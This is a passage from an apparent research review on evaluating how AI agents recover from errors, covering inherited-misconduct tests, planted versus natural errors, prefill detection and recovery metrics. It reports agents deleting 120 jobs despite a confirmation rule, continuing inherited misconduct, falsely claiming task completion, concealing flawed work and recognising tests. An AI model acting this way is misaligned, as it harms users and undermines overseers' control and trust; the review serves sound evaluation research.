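In the July round, Mythos 5 continued inherited misconduct more than a hundred times as often as Opus 5 and 17 times as often as Opus 4.8. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes its behaviour in Anthropic's own tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. A general assessment of behaviour can therefore miss a large difference in how models handle inherited misconduct.

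The more realistic environments reduced how often models mentioned being tested. Opus 5 did so in 2.8% of the continuation runs. But it could still distinguish the evaluation from real use when asked, and UK AISI warns that models may act on such knowledge without mentioning it. The low rate for Opus 5 is encouraging but may not carry over to real research.

### Destructive actions by coding agents

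Most tests in the system cards measure whether an agent causes damage in the first place. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran an automated audit with about 3,200 investigations per model. An investigating model creates situations, and a judge scores the tested model's behaviour. One measure, reckless tool use, covers consequential actions that go beyond the user's request and could be hard to reverse. Opus 5 did significantly better on this measure than earlier models, but it ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8.

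In one run, Opus 5 received a reminder that any deletion needed the user's confirmation in the current turn. The user had asked it in the previous turn to "clean up the batch". Opus 5 considered the reminder in its private reasoning, decided that the earlier request was enough, and deleted 120 jobs without raising the question with the user.

The system cards report progress in several newer models, but not a steady decline in every kind of damage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, from May, reports substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than for Opus 4.7. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took such actions to achieve a user's goal. Its internal activations suggested that it represented these actions as transgressive while taking them, so ignorance of the rules doesn't seem to fully explain them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude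 Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that the new model was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have completed a task.

A recovery test would begin where the run with the 120 jobs stops. It would measure whether the agent realises it lacked permission, restores what it can and tells the user which jobs are gone. The audit covers the last step by measuring whether a model fails to disclose its own bad or lazy behaviour. Opus 5 improved considerably on this measure, although its confessions were sometimes overdramatic or distracting.

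*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the evaluators in that card are mostly from the same model family as the tested model. Their agreement may reflect shared assumptions, for example about which omissions a user would mind.

Another of Anthropic's tests plants a flaw and directly scores whether the model discloses it. The model receives a small code base and a dataset to analyse. Either the data contains a flaw, such as missing values, or the existing code mishandles the data, for example by recording broken measurements as zero. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 all identified the problem in every case. Anthropic describes these errors as obvious, and the models had not made them. The perfect scores are therefore compatible with Mythos 5's 13.6% in the continuation evaluation, where the problem appeared in the model's own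 history and reporting it meant admitting that its earlier work was wrong.

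## Planted mistakes compared with an agent's own

In UK AISI's continuation evaluation, a separate model wrote the misconduct that the tested model inherited. In most of the other experiments, the error also came from a script, a person or another model. Whether the results carry over to an agent's own mistakes depends on who wrote the text around the error, whether the agent can tell that someone inserted it, and whether the agent would have made such a mistake itself.

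### Continuing from another model's text

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) varied the source of the text around a planted error. Seven open models each began to solve a maths problem and stopped after 100 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B then added a mistake to this opening, for example by moving a decimal point or changing a multiplication to a division, and the tested model finished the solution. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered opening used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B detected the contradiction with the problem and went back to 1.2.

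In another condition, all seven models continued from the same set of openings, which another model had written and which had mistakes planted in the same way. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
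| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |

R1 and QwQ are both reasoning models, but only QwQ did much worse when a solution opened with another model's text. Silver and colleagues read QwQ's solutions and found that whether it began its usual self-checking depended on the style of the opening. The gap was smaller on harder competition problems, where QwQ scored 61.6% after its own openings and 50.8% after another model's.

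QwQ ranks second of the seven models when it continues its own text and fourth when it continues another model's. A benchmark that gives every model the same history, as Recovery-Bench does, could therefore underrate a model with a distinctive style. For the other six, the source of the opening changed accuracy on GSM8K by at most 4.2 points, so this may affect only a few models.

Style may not explain all of QwQ's gap. QwQ tends to write at length, so 100 tokens of its own text probably cover less of the solution than 100 tokens of another model's, leaving it more room to recover.

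Llama 3.1 405B wrote the mistakes in both conditions, so neither contains the tested model's own mistakes. Silver and colleagues warn that this may have made recovery artificially easy. Their comparison measures the effect of the surrounding text, but not how well a model recovers from its own mistakes.

### Recognising inserted text

A model may respond differently to a planted mistake if it can tell that the mistake is not its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured detection and resistance separately. A model detects inserted text if, when asked, it correctly identifies the text as not its own. It resists if its continuation moves away from the inserted text and back towards what it would normally say, whether or not it mentions the insertion.

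Planted errors don't work well for such a test, because a model may reject an error just because it is wrong. Wang and colleagues instead used harmless preferences, such as a choice between indie games and blockbuster games. They started with 1,527 questions, asked each in seven wordings, and kept only those that the tested model always answered the same way. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice in the model's thinking, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier answer. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had written its earlier messages, and it could reply only "me" or "not me".

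When its thinking was tampered with, Claude Opus 4.5 distinguished inserted texts from genuine ones with a balanced accuracy of 67.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of inserted texts it disowned and the share of genuine texts it accepted, so guessing gives 50%. Opus 4.5 accepted all the genuine texts, so it disowned 35.2% of the inserted ones (2 × 67.6 − 100). It resisted the inserted thinking in 48.6% of cases.

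Opus 4.5 often did one without the other, and which one depended on where the text was.

| Inserted text | Resisted but did not detect | Detected but did not resist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking | 25% | 11% |
| Start of the answer | 12% | 28% |
| Complete earlier answer | 28% | 4% |

Across all models and conditions, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.08). The two also seem to rely on different cues. When another model reworded the inserted thinking, Anthropic's models detected it much more often, but their resistance hardly changed. Resistance depended mainly on whether the inserted thinking argued against the model's usual preference.

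The format of the Opus 4.5 test weakens its result. Outsiders can't write into that model's hidden thinking, so the researchers put a block labelled as thinking into its visible reply, and the block may have looked suspicious.

A measured recovery rate could be too high or too low if the agent recognises that the mistake was planted. Suppose an experimenter plants a wrong fare in the booking agent's reasoning. If the agent recognises the text as someone else's, it may treat the mistake like a user's. Tsui found that models correct users' mistakes far more readily than their own, so the measured rate would be too high. The agent might instead take the insertion as a hint about how the experimenter wants it to continue and go along with it, which would make the measured rate too low.

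A model can also raise its score by resisting an insertion it hasn't detected. If it drifts back to its usual answer to a maths problem, it will usually get the problem right without ever finding the planted error. Wang and colleagues didn't test recovery from task errors, so the size of these effects is unknown. But detection and resistance are so weakly related that discarding the runs in which a model detects the insertion wouldn't be enough to correct a recovery rate.

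### Recognition in longer histories

Wang and colleagues also showed models histories in which an agent had begun to misbehave, similar to those in UK AISI's evaluation. When asked, Opus 4.5 said 88% of them were not its own. This figure has no control, because a control would require serious misconduct by Opus 4.5 itself, which is hard to produce. The model may have recognised the insertions, or it may have judged that it would never act that way.

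In UK AISI's tests, models rarely remarked that someone else had written the history. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding, because they asked the question directly. In a further test, they replaced single turns in ordinary conversations and had 14 models either judge the turns or simply continue. Opus 4.6 judged best, with an AUROC of 0.80, meaning it would rate a random replaced turn as more suspicious than a random original one 80% of the time. Models that only had to continue almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. The absence of such remarks in a transcript is therefore weak evidence that the model took the text for its own.

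Histories from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from software projects, revealed two confounds. Gemini and GPT-5.2 had a success bias, claiming successful runs as their own more readily than failed ones. Opus 4.6 disowned almost every run, including most of its own successes.

Success bias matters in a recovery test because only the faulted runs contain mistakes. A biased model is more likely to disown the faulted history, whoever wrote it. It may then criticise the work more freely, which would raise its recovery rate, or be less likely to take responsibility for repairing the damage, which would lower it. The bias can also look like self-recognition. If all the failed runs in a test come from other models, a model that disowns every failure will classify those runs correctly even if it can't recognise its own work.

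The other confound was a formatting fault. When Inspect, the software that ran the tests, reloaded GPT-5.2's messages, it added tags visible only in the raw requests to the model. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign that the messages weren't its own, and removing them substantially changed how often models denied writing the text.

In a recovery test, tags that appear only around a planted error would show the agent where to look. Its detection rate would rise even though it was no better at finding errors. Unfamiliar formatting might also lower an agent's recovery rate by disrupting it, as another model's style seems to have disrupted QwQ.

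### Training on artificial errors

A planted mistake may be the wrong kind of mistake even if its insertion is undetectable. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach three small models to correct themselves by planting errors in their training examples. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

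Researchers studied the mistakes that models made after training on correct solutions only, then wrote a program to imitate them. When a solution adds 9,872 and 86,380, for example, the program might carry a digit wrongly and write 106,252 instead of 96,252. The training example then continues with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. One fifth of the examples contained one to four such errors. The models learned to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error.

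The artificial errors matched the natural ones closely. For each model, Wu and colleagues took 100 multiplication runs containing a natural error and had the program generate 10,000 errors at the same point. The exact natural error was among them in 95.3% to 99.0% of cases.

To test the trained models, the researchers gave them solutions that stopped right after an error.

| Model and task | Recognised artificial errors | Recognised natural errors |
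| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the best of these cases, Qwen2.5 on multiplication, the share of errors the model corrected fell from 99% to 40%. In a quarter of its failed corrections, it repeated the original mistake. The training improved final accuracy in multiplication by less than 5%. In Sudoku, two models gained roughly 10% and Gemma 3 gained nothing.

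This is probably because natural errors depend on context. The program puts an error at a random step, which the model would often have got right, so the model's own calculation contradicts the planted number. A natural error occurs where the model's calculation goes wrong, and repeating the calculation tends to give the same wrong number. A model can therefore miss a natural error even if the same error appeared in its training data.

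This suggests that recovery rates for planted errors often overestimate how well agents recover from their own. Similarly, Mohammadi's judge and the reward models that Lim and colleagues tested did much better on artificial errors than on real cases. In computer use, corrections of agents' own kinds of mistakes were also better training data than corrections of people's mistakes.

However, Wu and colleagues trained models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and both tasks are very simple. The natural errors came from a version of each model trained without planted errors, not from the tested version. The researchers also counted an error as recognised only if the model admitted it in the next step. The size of the gap may be quite different for a large agent that can run tests or reread a file.

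Wu and colleagues also tried having language models write the errors. The models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made an implausible one. Several experiments in earlier sections used model-written errors, including Tsui's GSM8K-SC and the tests by Ding and Zhang. Newer models may write more convincing errors, but researchers who use them should check that they do.

### Real and injected errors in one benchmark

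The most direct comparison would give the same agents both real and injected errors. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) provides the material for this. Its 10,626 cases involve plans with several tool calls, some of which can run in parallel. The agent receives a flawed plan or tool result from the previous round and has to find the problem and revise the plan.

| Level | Cases from real runs | Cases with injected errors |
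| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: an error in the latest round | 1,421 | 2,612 |
| 2: errors that spread or accumulate over several rounds | 1,391 | 5,202 |

A language model graded the plans and the reasoning behind them on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 69.2 at Level 1 and 66.9 at Level 2, although about 94% of its tasks eventually succeeded at each level. Guan and colleagues don't report separate scores for real and injected errors, so the benchmark doesn't yet show whether agents handle them differently. Each case's origin is known, so splitting the scores would take very little work.

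Injected errors make up 65% of the cases at Level 1 and 79% at Level 2, so a difference in scores between the levels could come partly from the kind of error and not only from its spread.

Guan and colleagues sorted the errors into 14 types and found all 14 in real runs by three OpenAI models. The injected types are therefore realistic, but agents may not make them as often or in the same places. In the real runs, the most common errors were parameters of the wrong type, invalid values, redundant calls and missing calls, while at Level 1 of the benchmark each type accounts for 5% to 10% of the cases. Near-perfect coverage of individual errors wasn't enough in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, so matching the types alone is weak evidence that a test is realistic.

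### Recovery in runs without planted faults

Studies of ordinary runs show what planted errors need to resemble. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs by seven models in three harnesses on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked each label.

Of the 610 successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error. That figure leaves out the 1,184 failed runs, so it isn't a recovery rate. If we assume that every failed run had an error and didn't recover, about 433 of the 1,617 runs with errors recovered, or 27%.

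Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar figure in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. In their 2,518 runs on software, terminal and science tasks, agents that made a mistake went on to solve the task 30.5% of the time. Most of these runs also come from Terminal-Bench, and the two collections may overlap, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

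Zhao and colleagues also identified the decisive error in each failure and what caused that error. False premises, where the agent acts on an unchecked assumption, caused 30.7%, gaps in knowledge 24.0% and neglected requirements 14.9%. Problems in the environment, grouped with causes that fit no other category, accounted for only 9.4%. This last group includes timeouts and missing tools, the loud faults that experiments usually inject. Such experiments therefore test how agents respond to a fairly rare cause of failure, at least in terminal tasks.

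In one run, GPT-5 had to find a project folder and build a website in it. Its command to enter the folder failed without an error message, and GPT-5 assumed it had worked. It then built the whole site in the wrong place and learned of the problem only 21 steps later, when another command reported that there was no project there. A quiet tool fault can produce a similar false belief by returning false information, but GPT-5's belief came from its own assumption.

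Error signals appeared in about the same share of successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). The agent responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends less on seeing a signal than on acting on it. But timing probably explains part of the gap. In failed runs, the chance to recover typically ended one step after the decisive error, while the first visible sign came about ten steps after it, so in many of these runs the agent had no signal to respond to in time.

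Natural errors also build on one another. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Level 2 of ParaRecover places injected errors at random in later steps, so they may not build on one another in the same way.

Agents never detected their first mistake in 38.5% of the runs that Rahman and colleagues analysed. Agents working on software tasks often overlooked their mistakes but still recovered because the environment gave them detailed feedback. Agents working in a terminal noticed their mistakes more often but remained stuck. An agent that rarely notices its mistakes could therefore still have a high recovery rate if errors are planted where feedback is plentiful.

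In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of them, but no response completely removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief that caused the problem. In 68 runs, evidence against the error was available before the end, but the agents acted on it in only 7.

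These numbers are weak evidence of how often such systems recover. The sample contains only failures, and a system that had fully removed its error would probably have succeeded and been left out. A language model also made all the annotations, and no one checked them against human annotations. The evidence is more useful for showing how recoveries fail, since a test that scores only whether an agent changes its plan would count some of these responses as successes.

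### Remedies and their costs

The most realistic test replays the tested agent's own errors. The experimenter runs the agent many times, finds its mistakes, restores the environment to the point just after each one and lets the agent continue. This takes more runs as agents improve. An agent that fails 10% of its tasks needs about 3,000 runs to produce 300 failures, and someone then has to find the mistake in each. The test should also include mistakes from successful runs, because a test built only from failed runs would consist of errors that the agent has already failed to repair once. Each agent gets its own set of cases, which makes agents harder to compare. A study could use shared histories to compare agents and each agent's own errors to check whether the ranking holds.

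As an easier approximation, Silver and colleagues suggest planting a wrong continuation to which the model assigns a high probability. This should be closer to the errors the model would make, but it requires access to the model's probabilities for each token, which providers of closed models often don't give.

Formatting inserted text to match the rest of the run removes some of the clues that it was planted. The experimenter can pass clean and faulted histories through the same software and inspect the raw requests for stray tags. In the prefill study, Wang and colleagues also found that imitating examples of a model's own writing reduced detection. But rewriting a passage can change or remove the planted mistake, so someone has to check it again. Inserting a correct passage in the same way would show how much the insertion itself affects the agent, but this would require an extra set of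 runs.

Studies can also report how often agents recognise the insertion. They should ask the agent after the run, because warning models beforehand made them more suspicious of genuine text as well. This adds only one short query per run, but measuring false alarms requires asking the same question about genuine histories, ideally including failed ones. The wording of the question also affects the detection rate. With the most effective prompt that Wang and colleagues tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the tampered thinking, compared with 35% in the main test.

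## Separating recovery from general ability

Even a test built from an agent's own mistakes may not measure recovery alone, because success after a fault depends on both the ability to do the task and the ability to deal with the fault. An agent that solves more tasks will usually also solve more of them after a fault, even if it is no better at recovering.

The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines robust success as the average success rate over all tasks and disturbances. It also defines a stricter version, which counts a task only if the agent solves it under every disturbance. Neither formula includes a run without disturbances, so a high score could come from good recovery or from general ability.

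### Measures that use a clean run

Let *c* be the share of tasks an agent solves in clean runs and *f* the share it solves when the same tasks contain a fault. The simplest measures of the damage are the difference, *c* − *f*, and the ratio, *f* ÷ *c*. The difference favours weak agents, because an agent that solves 10% of tasks can't lose more than 10 percentage points. The ratio avoids this limit but is biased in a different way.

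To see the bias, split the tasks into those the agent solves when clean and those it doesn't. Let *q* be the share of the first group that it also solves with the fault, and *g* the share of the second group that it solves with the fault, perhaps by luck. Then

*f* = *c* × *q* + (1 − *c*) × *g*

and dividing by *c* gives

*f* ÷ *c* = *q* + *g* × (1 − *c*) ÷ *c*

The last term is small for a strong agent and large for a weak one, because a weak agent fails more tasks without a fault and so has more chances to solve one by luck when a fault is injected. The ratio equals *q* only if the agent also solved without a fault every task it solves with one.

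An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Agent A solves 80 of 100 tasks in clean runs and 60 in runs with a fault. Agent B solves 40 in clean runs and 34 with a fault. Of the 60 tasks A solves with a fault, it also solves 58 in clean runs. For B, the overlap is 28 of 34. The last row of the table compares the end state of each faulted run with the end state of the same agent's clean run.

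| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success with the fault (*f*) | 60% | 34% | A |
| Difference (*c* − *f*) | 20 points | 6 points | B |
| Ratio (*f* ÷ *c*) | 0.75 | 0.85 | B |
| Success among tasks solved when clean (*q*) | 72.5% | 70% | A |
| Same end state as its own clean run | 62% | 70% | B |

With faults injected, each agent solves 10% of the tasks it failed in the clean run (*g* = 0.1). This adds 0.15 to B's ratio and 0.025 to A's, which reverses their order. B leads on the last measure because it often fails a task the same way in both runs, for example by leaving the database unchanged, so the two wrong end states match.

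Someone choosing an agent for real work would care most about *f*, since an agent that handles faults well is no use if it can't do the task. The other measures matter to researchers who want to know what the fault changed.

### Why one clean run is not enough

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 tasks on every attempt, and the experimenter injects a fault that has no effect. In the clean run, the agent solves 80 tasks. In the faulted run, it solves about 64 of those 80 and 16 of the other 20. Its overall success rate is still 80%, but *q* is also 80%, as if the fault had made the agent fail a fifth of the tasks it could do.

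A second clean run exposes the mistake, because the agent again solves only about 64 of the original 80. The difference between the two rates is the fault's true effect, which is zero. The same correction works for end states. In Kraishan's experiment, the end states of two clean runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Judging faulted runs against a single clean run would have made timeouts, renamed parameters and altered values each seem to spoil about 40% of runs.

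The correction can also change how two models compare. In Kraishan's matched trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking recovered from 68.3% of faults and DeepSeek-V3 from 42.1%. But Claude's clean runs matched each other in 84.4% of cases and DeepSeek-V3's in 41.7%. Claude's recovery rate was therefore 16 points below its clean-run baseline, while DeepSeek-V3's was about the same as its baseline. Most of Claude's 26-point lead could come from being more consistent. This isn't enough evidence that DeepSeek-V3 recovers better, because its baseline comes from only 24 pairs of clean runs and has a margin of error of about 20 points.

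Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't eliminate variation between runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used temperature 0 wherever the model allowed it and ran each task five times, yet the agents often solved a task in one run and failed it in another. Kong and colleagues, in AEGIS, attribute every failure after a fault to that fault, so they probably include some failures that would have happened anyway. Keeping only tasks that the agent solves five times out of five helps, but a task with an 80% chance of success still passes this filter about a third of the time.

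Rabanser and colleagues measure fault robustness with the ratio *f* ÷ *c*, capped at 1. The cap biases the average slightly downward. If a harmless fault gives a ratio of 0.9 half the time and 1.1 half the time, the average should be 1, but the cap lowers it to 0.95. Reporting the uncapped ratio with its margin of error would avoid this.

### Easy tasks, extra faults and perfect scores

Measuring recovery only on tasks that an agent solves without injected faults gives a weak agent an easier test, because the tasks it can solve are mostly easy. Repeating the fault-free runs doesn't correct for this.

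Suppose agents A and B now each behave the same way every time, so the ratio equals *q*, which is 75% for A and 85% for B. Half of the 100 tasks are easy and half are hard.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy tasks: solved with the fault ÷ solved when clean | 45 of 50 (90%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Hard tasks: solved with the fault ÷ solved when clean | 15 of 30 (50%) | 0 of 0 |
| All tasks | 60 of 80 (75%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |

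Agent A can recover more often than agent B on easy tasks but have a lower overall recovery rate if only A's rate includes hard tasks. Comparing the agents on tasks that both solve removes this bias, but provides no evidence about recovery on the hard tasks. The size of the bias depends on the benchmark. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic relationship between robustness and task difficulty.

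Agents can also encounter different numbers of faults. In *ReliabilityBench* (2026), the intensity setting determines the probability of a fault on each tool call, so an agent that makes more calls encounters more faults. At a probability of 0.2, an agent that makes three calls encounters at least one fault in 49% of runs, and one that makes ten calls does in 89%. If each fault has a 10% chance of ruining the run, 94% of the shorter runs and 82% of the longer ones avoid being ruined by a fault. The two agents handle each fault equally well, but the one that makes more calls looks more fragile. An agent that gives up early would look robust for the same reason.

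Injecting exactly one fault per run removes much of this difference, but an agent that gets further may still encounter its fault at a later and harder step. Starting agents from a fixed history, as GUI-RobustEval does, also controls how old the error is, which matters because agents succeed less often when the error is older. However, the agent then has to continue from work it might never have produced.

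Finally, a test can be too easy to separate strong agents. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and most had fault robustness close to the maximum. They conclude that models handle technical failures gracefully. But their faults were mainly tool and authentication errors, which are usually easy to detect, so the result may not extend to faults that are harder to detect. Differences near the maximum are also hard to measure. One of their benchmarks has only 26 tasks, so a single task changes the success rate by almost 4 percentage points. Harder faults would make differences between agents clearer, as long as every task can still be completed.

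### What a regression can add

A regression can take account of the task, the agent and the fault together. One version models the log-odds of success, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that an agent solves a task:

log-odds = ability − difficulty − fault × (harm − recovery)

Each agent has a value for ability and one for recovery, each task has a difficulty, and each type of fault has a harm. "Fault" is 1 in a faulted run and 0 in a clean one. Clean runs therefore determine ability and difficulty, and recovery is how much better or worse an agent copes with faults than the other terms predict. If recovery hardly varies between agents, ability explains their results under faults. If it varies a lot, the next question is whether it rises with ability.

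This approach uses all the tasks, including those an agent solves only sometimes, and separates difficulty from recovery if different agents attempt the same tasks. But how the agents compare depends on the scale. In the first invented example, the fault cuts A's odds of success from 4 to 1.5, a fall of 63%, and B's from 0.67 to 0.52, a fall of 23%. On this scale, B copes much better, although A has the higher *q*.

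If each agent has only a few clean runs, the estimate of its general ability will be rough, and the recovery term may include some of that ability. Adjusting for clean success can also remove some of the recovery skill being measured, because clean runs already contain natural mistakes and recoveries, as Zhao and colleagues found on Terminal-Bench.

### Training agents to recover

If recovery is a separate skill, training should be able to improve it without making the agent much better at clean tasks. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained open models on more than 50,000 runs, about 80% of which contained a tool failure followed by a recovery written by GPT-5. During the test, the software also matched each failure to the closest of more than 55 known failures and supplied the recovery action for that match.

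The recovery rate here is the share of encountered failures that were recovered. For Gemma-3-12B, it rose from 23.75% to 89.68% (the abstract also gives 89.86%). The table compares the original models with versions trained only on successful runs and with PALADIN. Each cell gives the recovery rate, then the share of tasks solved.

| Model | Original | Trained on successful runs | PALADIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
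| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8%, 23.6% | 32.8%, 57.4% | 89.7%, 78.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7%, 37.5% | 33.5%, 60.4% | 94.7%, 79.5% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9%, 52.9% | 51.4%, 56.8% | 96.1%, 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8%, 17.5% | 49.2%, 47.3% | 79.8%, 78.7% |

The table doesn't show whether success on clean runs rose under PALADIN, because the share of tasks solved combines clean and faulted runs. The gain could come entirely from the faulted runs, or the models could also have become better at using tools in general. The original models solved so few tasks that general improvement probably accounts for some of the gain.

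The middle column is better evidence that general ability can improve without a similar improvement in recovery. Training on successful runs raised the share of tasks solved by 34 points for Gemma and 23 for Qwen, but Gemma's recovery rate rose by only 9 points and Qwen's fell by 4. Llama doesn't fit this pattern, since both of its rates rose by nearly 30 points.

Vuddanti and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between recovery and task success. They conclude that recovery directly drives task completion, but greater general ability would raise both rates and produce the same correlation.

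Much of PALADIN's recovery also comes from the list of known failures. Without it, recovery rates fell by 15 to 31 points. Gemma's fell to 61.4%, still well above the 32.8% for training on successful runs, so the model itself probably learned something about recovery. It is less certain how far this carries over to real tools, because GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the runs, using guidelines that listed the expected recovery strategies.

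*Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two abilities. It builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts the same task several times and learns from how its attempts compare. When an attempt fails, Fission-GRPO adds an error message and has the model make several new attempts from that point, so the model practises on the mistakes it currently makes.

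They tested Qwen3-8B on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, the source of Kraishan's tasks, and split its success into two parts. One-shot success means solving a task without triggering an error, and the error recovery rate is the share of runs with at least one error that still succeed. One-shot success was 1.75 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, and the recovery rate was 5.7 points higher. Overall accuracy rose from 42.75% to 46.75%.

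One-shot success, the closest measure here to clean success, also rose, though by less. If it is a share of all tasks, it accounts for 1.75 of the 4 points gained overall, and recovery accounts for the other 2.25. The recovery rates are also not perfectly comparable, because each version of the model faced the errors that arose in its own runs. A model that learns to avoid simple errors is left with harder ones, so its recovery rate would understate its ability to recover.

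More training alone doesn't seem to explain Fission-GRPO's advantage. With the same number of training updates, ordinary GRPO reached 41.75% and Fission-GRPO 46.75%. In a second comparison, with fewer updates for both, they reached 43.75% and 46.12%. Practising recovery also seems to improve ordinary performance. On the retail part of τ-bench, which consists of customer-service tasks without injected faults, Qwen3-8B's success rate was 51.3% after Fission-GRPO and 39.1% after GRPO.

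### A proposed law of recovery

Two of PALADIN's authors have since proposed a formula that predicts how well an agent recovers from its success rate and cost. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, define expected recovery regret (ERR) as the extra loss an agent suffers compared with the best possible way of recovering:

ERR(π) = *L*(π) − *L*(π*)

Here π is the agent's policy, π* is the best policy, and *L* is the expected loss over a run. Each step adds 1 to the loss if it ends in an unresolved tool failure, plus a smaller amount for the tokens used. Each step's weight is the previous step's weight multiplied by a discount factor γ of 0.9, so later steps count less.

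Nobody knows the best way of recovering, so ERR can't be measured directly. The proposed law estimates it from an efficiency score (ES):

ES = success rate under faults ÷ (1 + λ × cost)

ERR ≈ (1 − ES) ÷ (1 − γ)

Cost ranges from 0 to 1, and its weight, λ, is 0.5. When γ is 0.9, the predicted regret is 10 × (1 − ES), where ES is the agent's efficiency score. For example, an agent with an ES of 0.814 should have a regret of 1.86.

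The derivation assumes that each step's cost has an upper limit, that small changes in a fault cause only small changes in loss, and that the kinds of fault stay the same over time. It also treats the extra loss as proportional to the cost of the failed steps, which is reasonable only if costs don't vary much between runs. When Vuddanti and Chittiprolu increased this variation, regret rose well above the prediction. They expect the law to fail as well when retries add almost no cost or when an agent's corrections permanently change its behaviour.

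The formula was tested on four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using four benchmarks and 200 runs for each combination of benchmark, model and recovery method.

| Recovery method | Efficiency score | Predicted regret | Observed regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.312 | 6.88 | 7.17 |
| Trained on successful runs | 0.504 | 4.96 | 5.02 |
| ToolReflect | 0.577 | 4.23 | 4.31 |
| CRITIC | 0.661 | 3.39 | 3.45 |
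| FORTIFY | 0.814 | 1.86 | 1.87 |

The predictions are within 5% of the observed values, but this is weaker support than it seems. The efficiency score and regret both depend on failures and cost, so an agent that fails less will almost inevitably have a higher score and lower regret. The close match in size is more surprising, especially since two other ways of combining success and cost missed by 15% and 19% on average. But the theory doesn't explain why the match is so close, because its derivation contains an unknown constant that Vuddanti and Chittiprolu absorb into the scale of the score without estimating it.

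The observed regrets are also hard to reconcile with their definition. Since the best possible method is unknown, Vuddanti and Chittiprolu compare each method with the best one they tested for the same model and benchmark. The best tested method must therefore have zero regret, yet the lowest regret in the table is 1.87. Either an unlisted method did better, or the table uses a different reference. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu acknowledge that the shared reference could explain part of the close match and that they have not repeated the test with a different one.

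Even if the law holds, it doesn't separate recovery from general ability. The efficiency score is based on success under faults and doesn't include a clean run. If agents A and B from the first invented example both had a cost of 0.2, their predicted regrets would be 4.5 and 6.9. A would look much better at recovering, mainly because it can do more of the tasks.

### Evidence for a separate skill

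The most direct evidence that recovery is separate from general ability would come from agents that do equally well on the same tasks in clean runs but consistently differ in how well they handle the same faults. Each agent would need several clean and several faulted runs of every task, with the fault at the same point. The difference would also have to reappear on new tasks and new types of fault. Otherwise it could be chance, or one agent could have learned the right response to a particular error message.

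Researchers would need to test many agents from different developers to find out how closely recovery correlates with general ability. The changed ranking in Recovery-Bench involves only five agents. Even with 30, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.73, so the true correlation could be weak or strong.

Training experiments can provide evidence with fewer models because they compare copies of the same model. One copy trains on recoveries and another on the same amount of successful work, and both are then run on tasks with and without faults. If the first copy improved mainly after faults and the second mainly in clean runs, a single general ability couldn't explain the result. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* used such matched training sets, but the copy trained on recoveries did better both with and without faults.

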